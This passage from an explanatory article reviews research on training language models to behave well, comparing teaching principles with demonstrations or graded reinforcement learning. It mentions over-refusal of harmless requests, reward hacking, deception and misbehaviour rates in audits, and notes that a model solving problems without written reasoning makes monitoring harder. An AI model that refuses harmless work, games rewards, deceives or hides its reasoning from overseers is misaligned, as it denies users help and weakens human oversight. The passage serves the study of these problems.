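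Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful even without such an accident. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring models' internal states.

### Do reasons work better than penalties?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their most direct evidence is that the rate fell to 3% with ethical discussion in the transcripts, compared with 15% without it, even though the model made acceptable choices in both sets. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

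Two of their other results make it less clear that the reasons were responsible. In the last step of producing the difficult advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than before training, even though the unrewritten answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The higher quality of the rewritten answers therefore mattered a great deal, but the improvement may have come from their reasons, their judgement or their consistency.

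The audits are the other problem. In that comparison, the model trained on the larger set of test-like dilemmas still did worse than the one trained on advice, even though the larger set appears to be the one with ethical discussion. If it is, giving reasons improved the score on familiar cases, but extending the improvement also required unfamiliar cases.

These experiments compared good examples with better ones and included no penalty, whereas Google's accident shows what can go wrong when a penalty falls on the wrong text. Reinforcement learning that scores behaviour can also generalise well. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations, and graded its answers for traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model trained only on ordinary data with the same compute, it did better in 44 of 53 evaluations and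 significantly worse in three, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. When the added conversations were all about health, the model also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking and deception.

This training graded the model without giving it explanations. Some of the grading criteria rewarded the model for explaining itself, for instance by stating a plan's remaining risks, so the method partly overlaps with teaching reasons. But the result suggests that training on varied, realistic situations can lead to good behaviour in new domains even when nobody spells out the principles.

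The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is still the most relevant evidence on the two errors together. Compared with SFT on plain answers, training on answers that first reason about the request reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal, which changing a threshold can't do. However, those models also wrote out their reasoning when answering, so they may have done better because they examined each request then, rather than because training had taught them a better rule. That explanation is less likely for the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who turned off separate reasoning in the datasets they compared. But their main tests count misbehaviour, so they don't show whether training a model to discuss ethics also makes it more reluctant to help with harmless requests.
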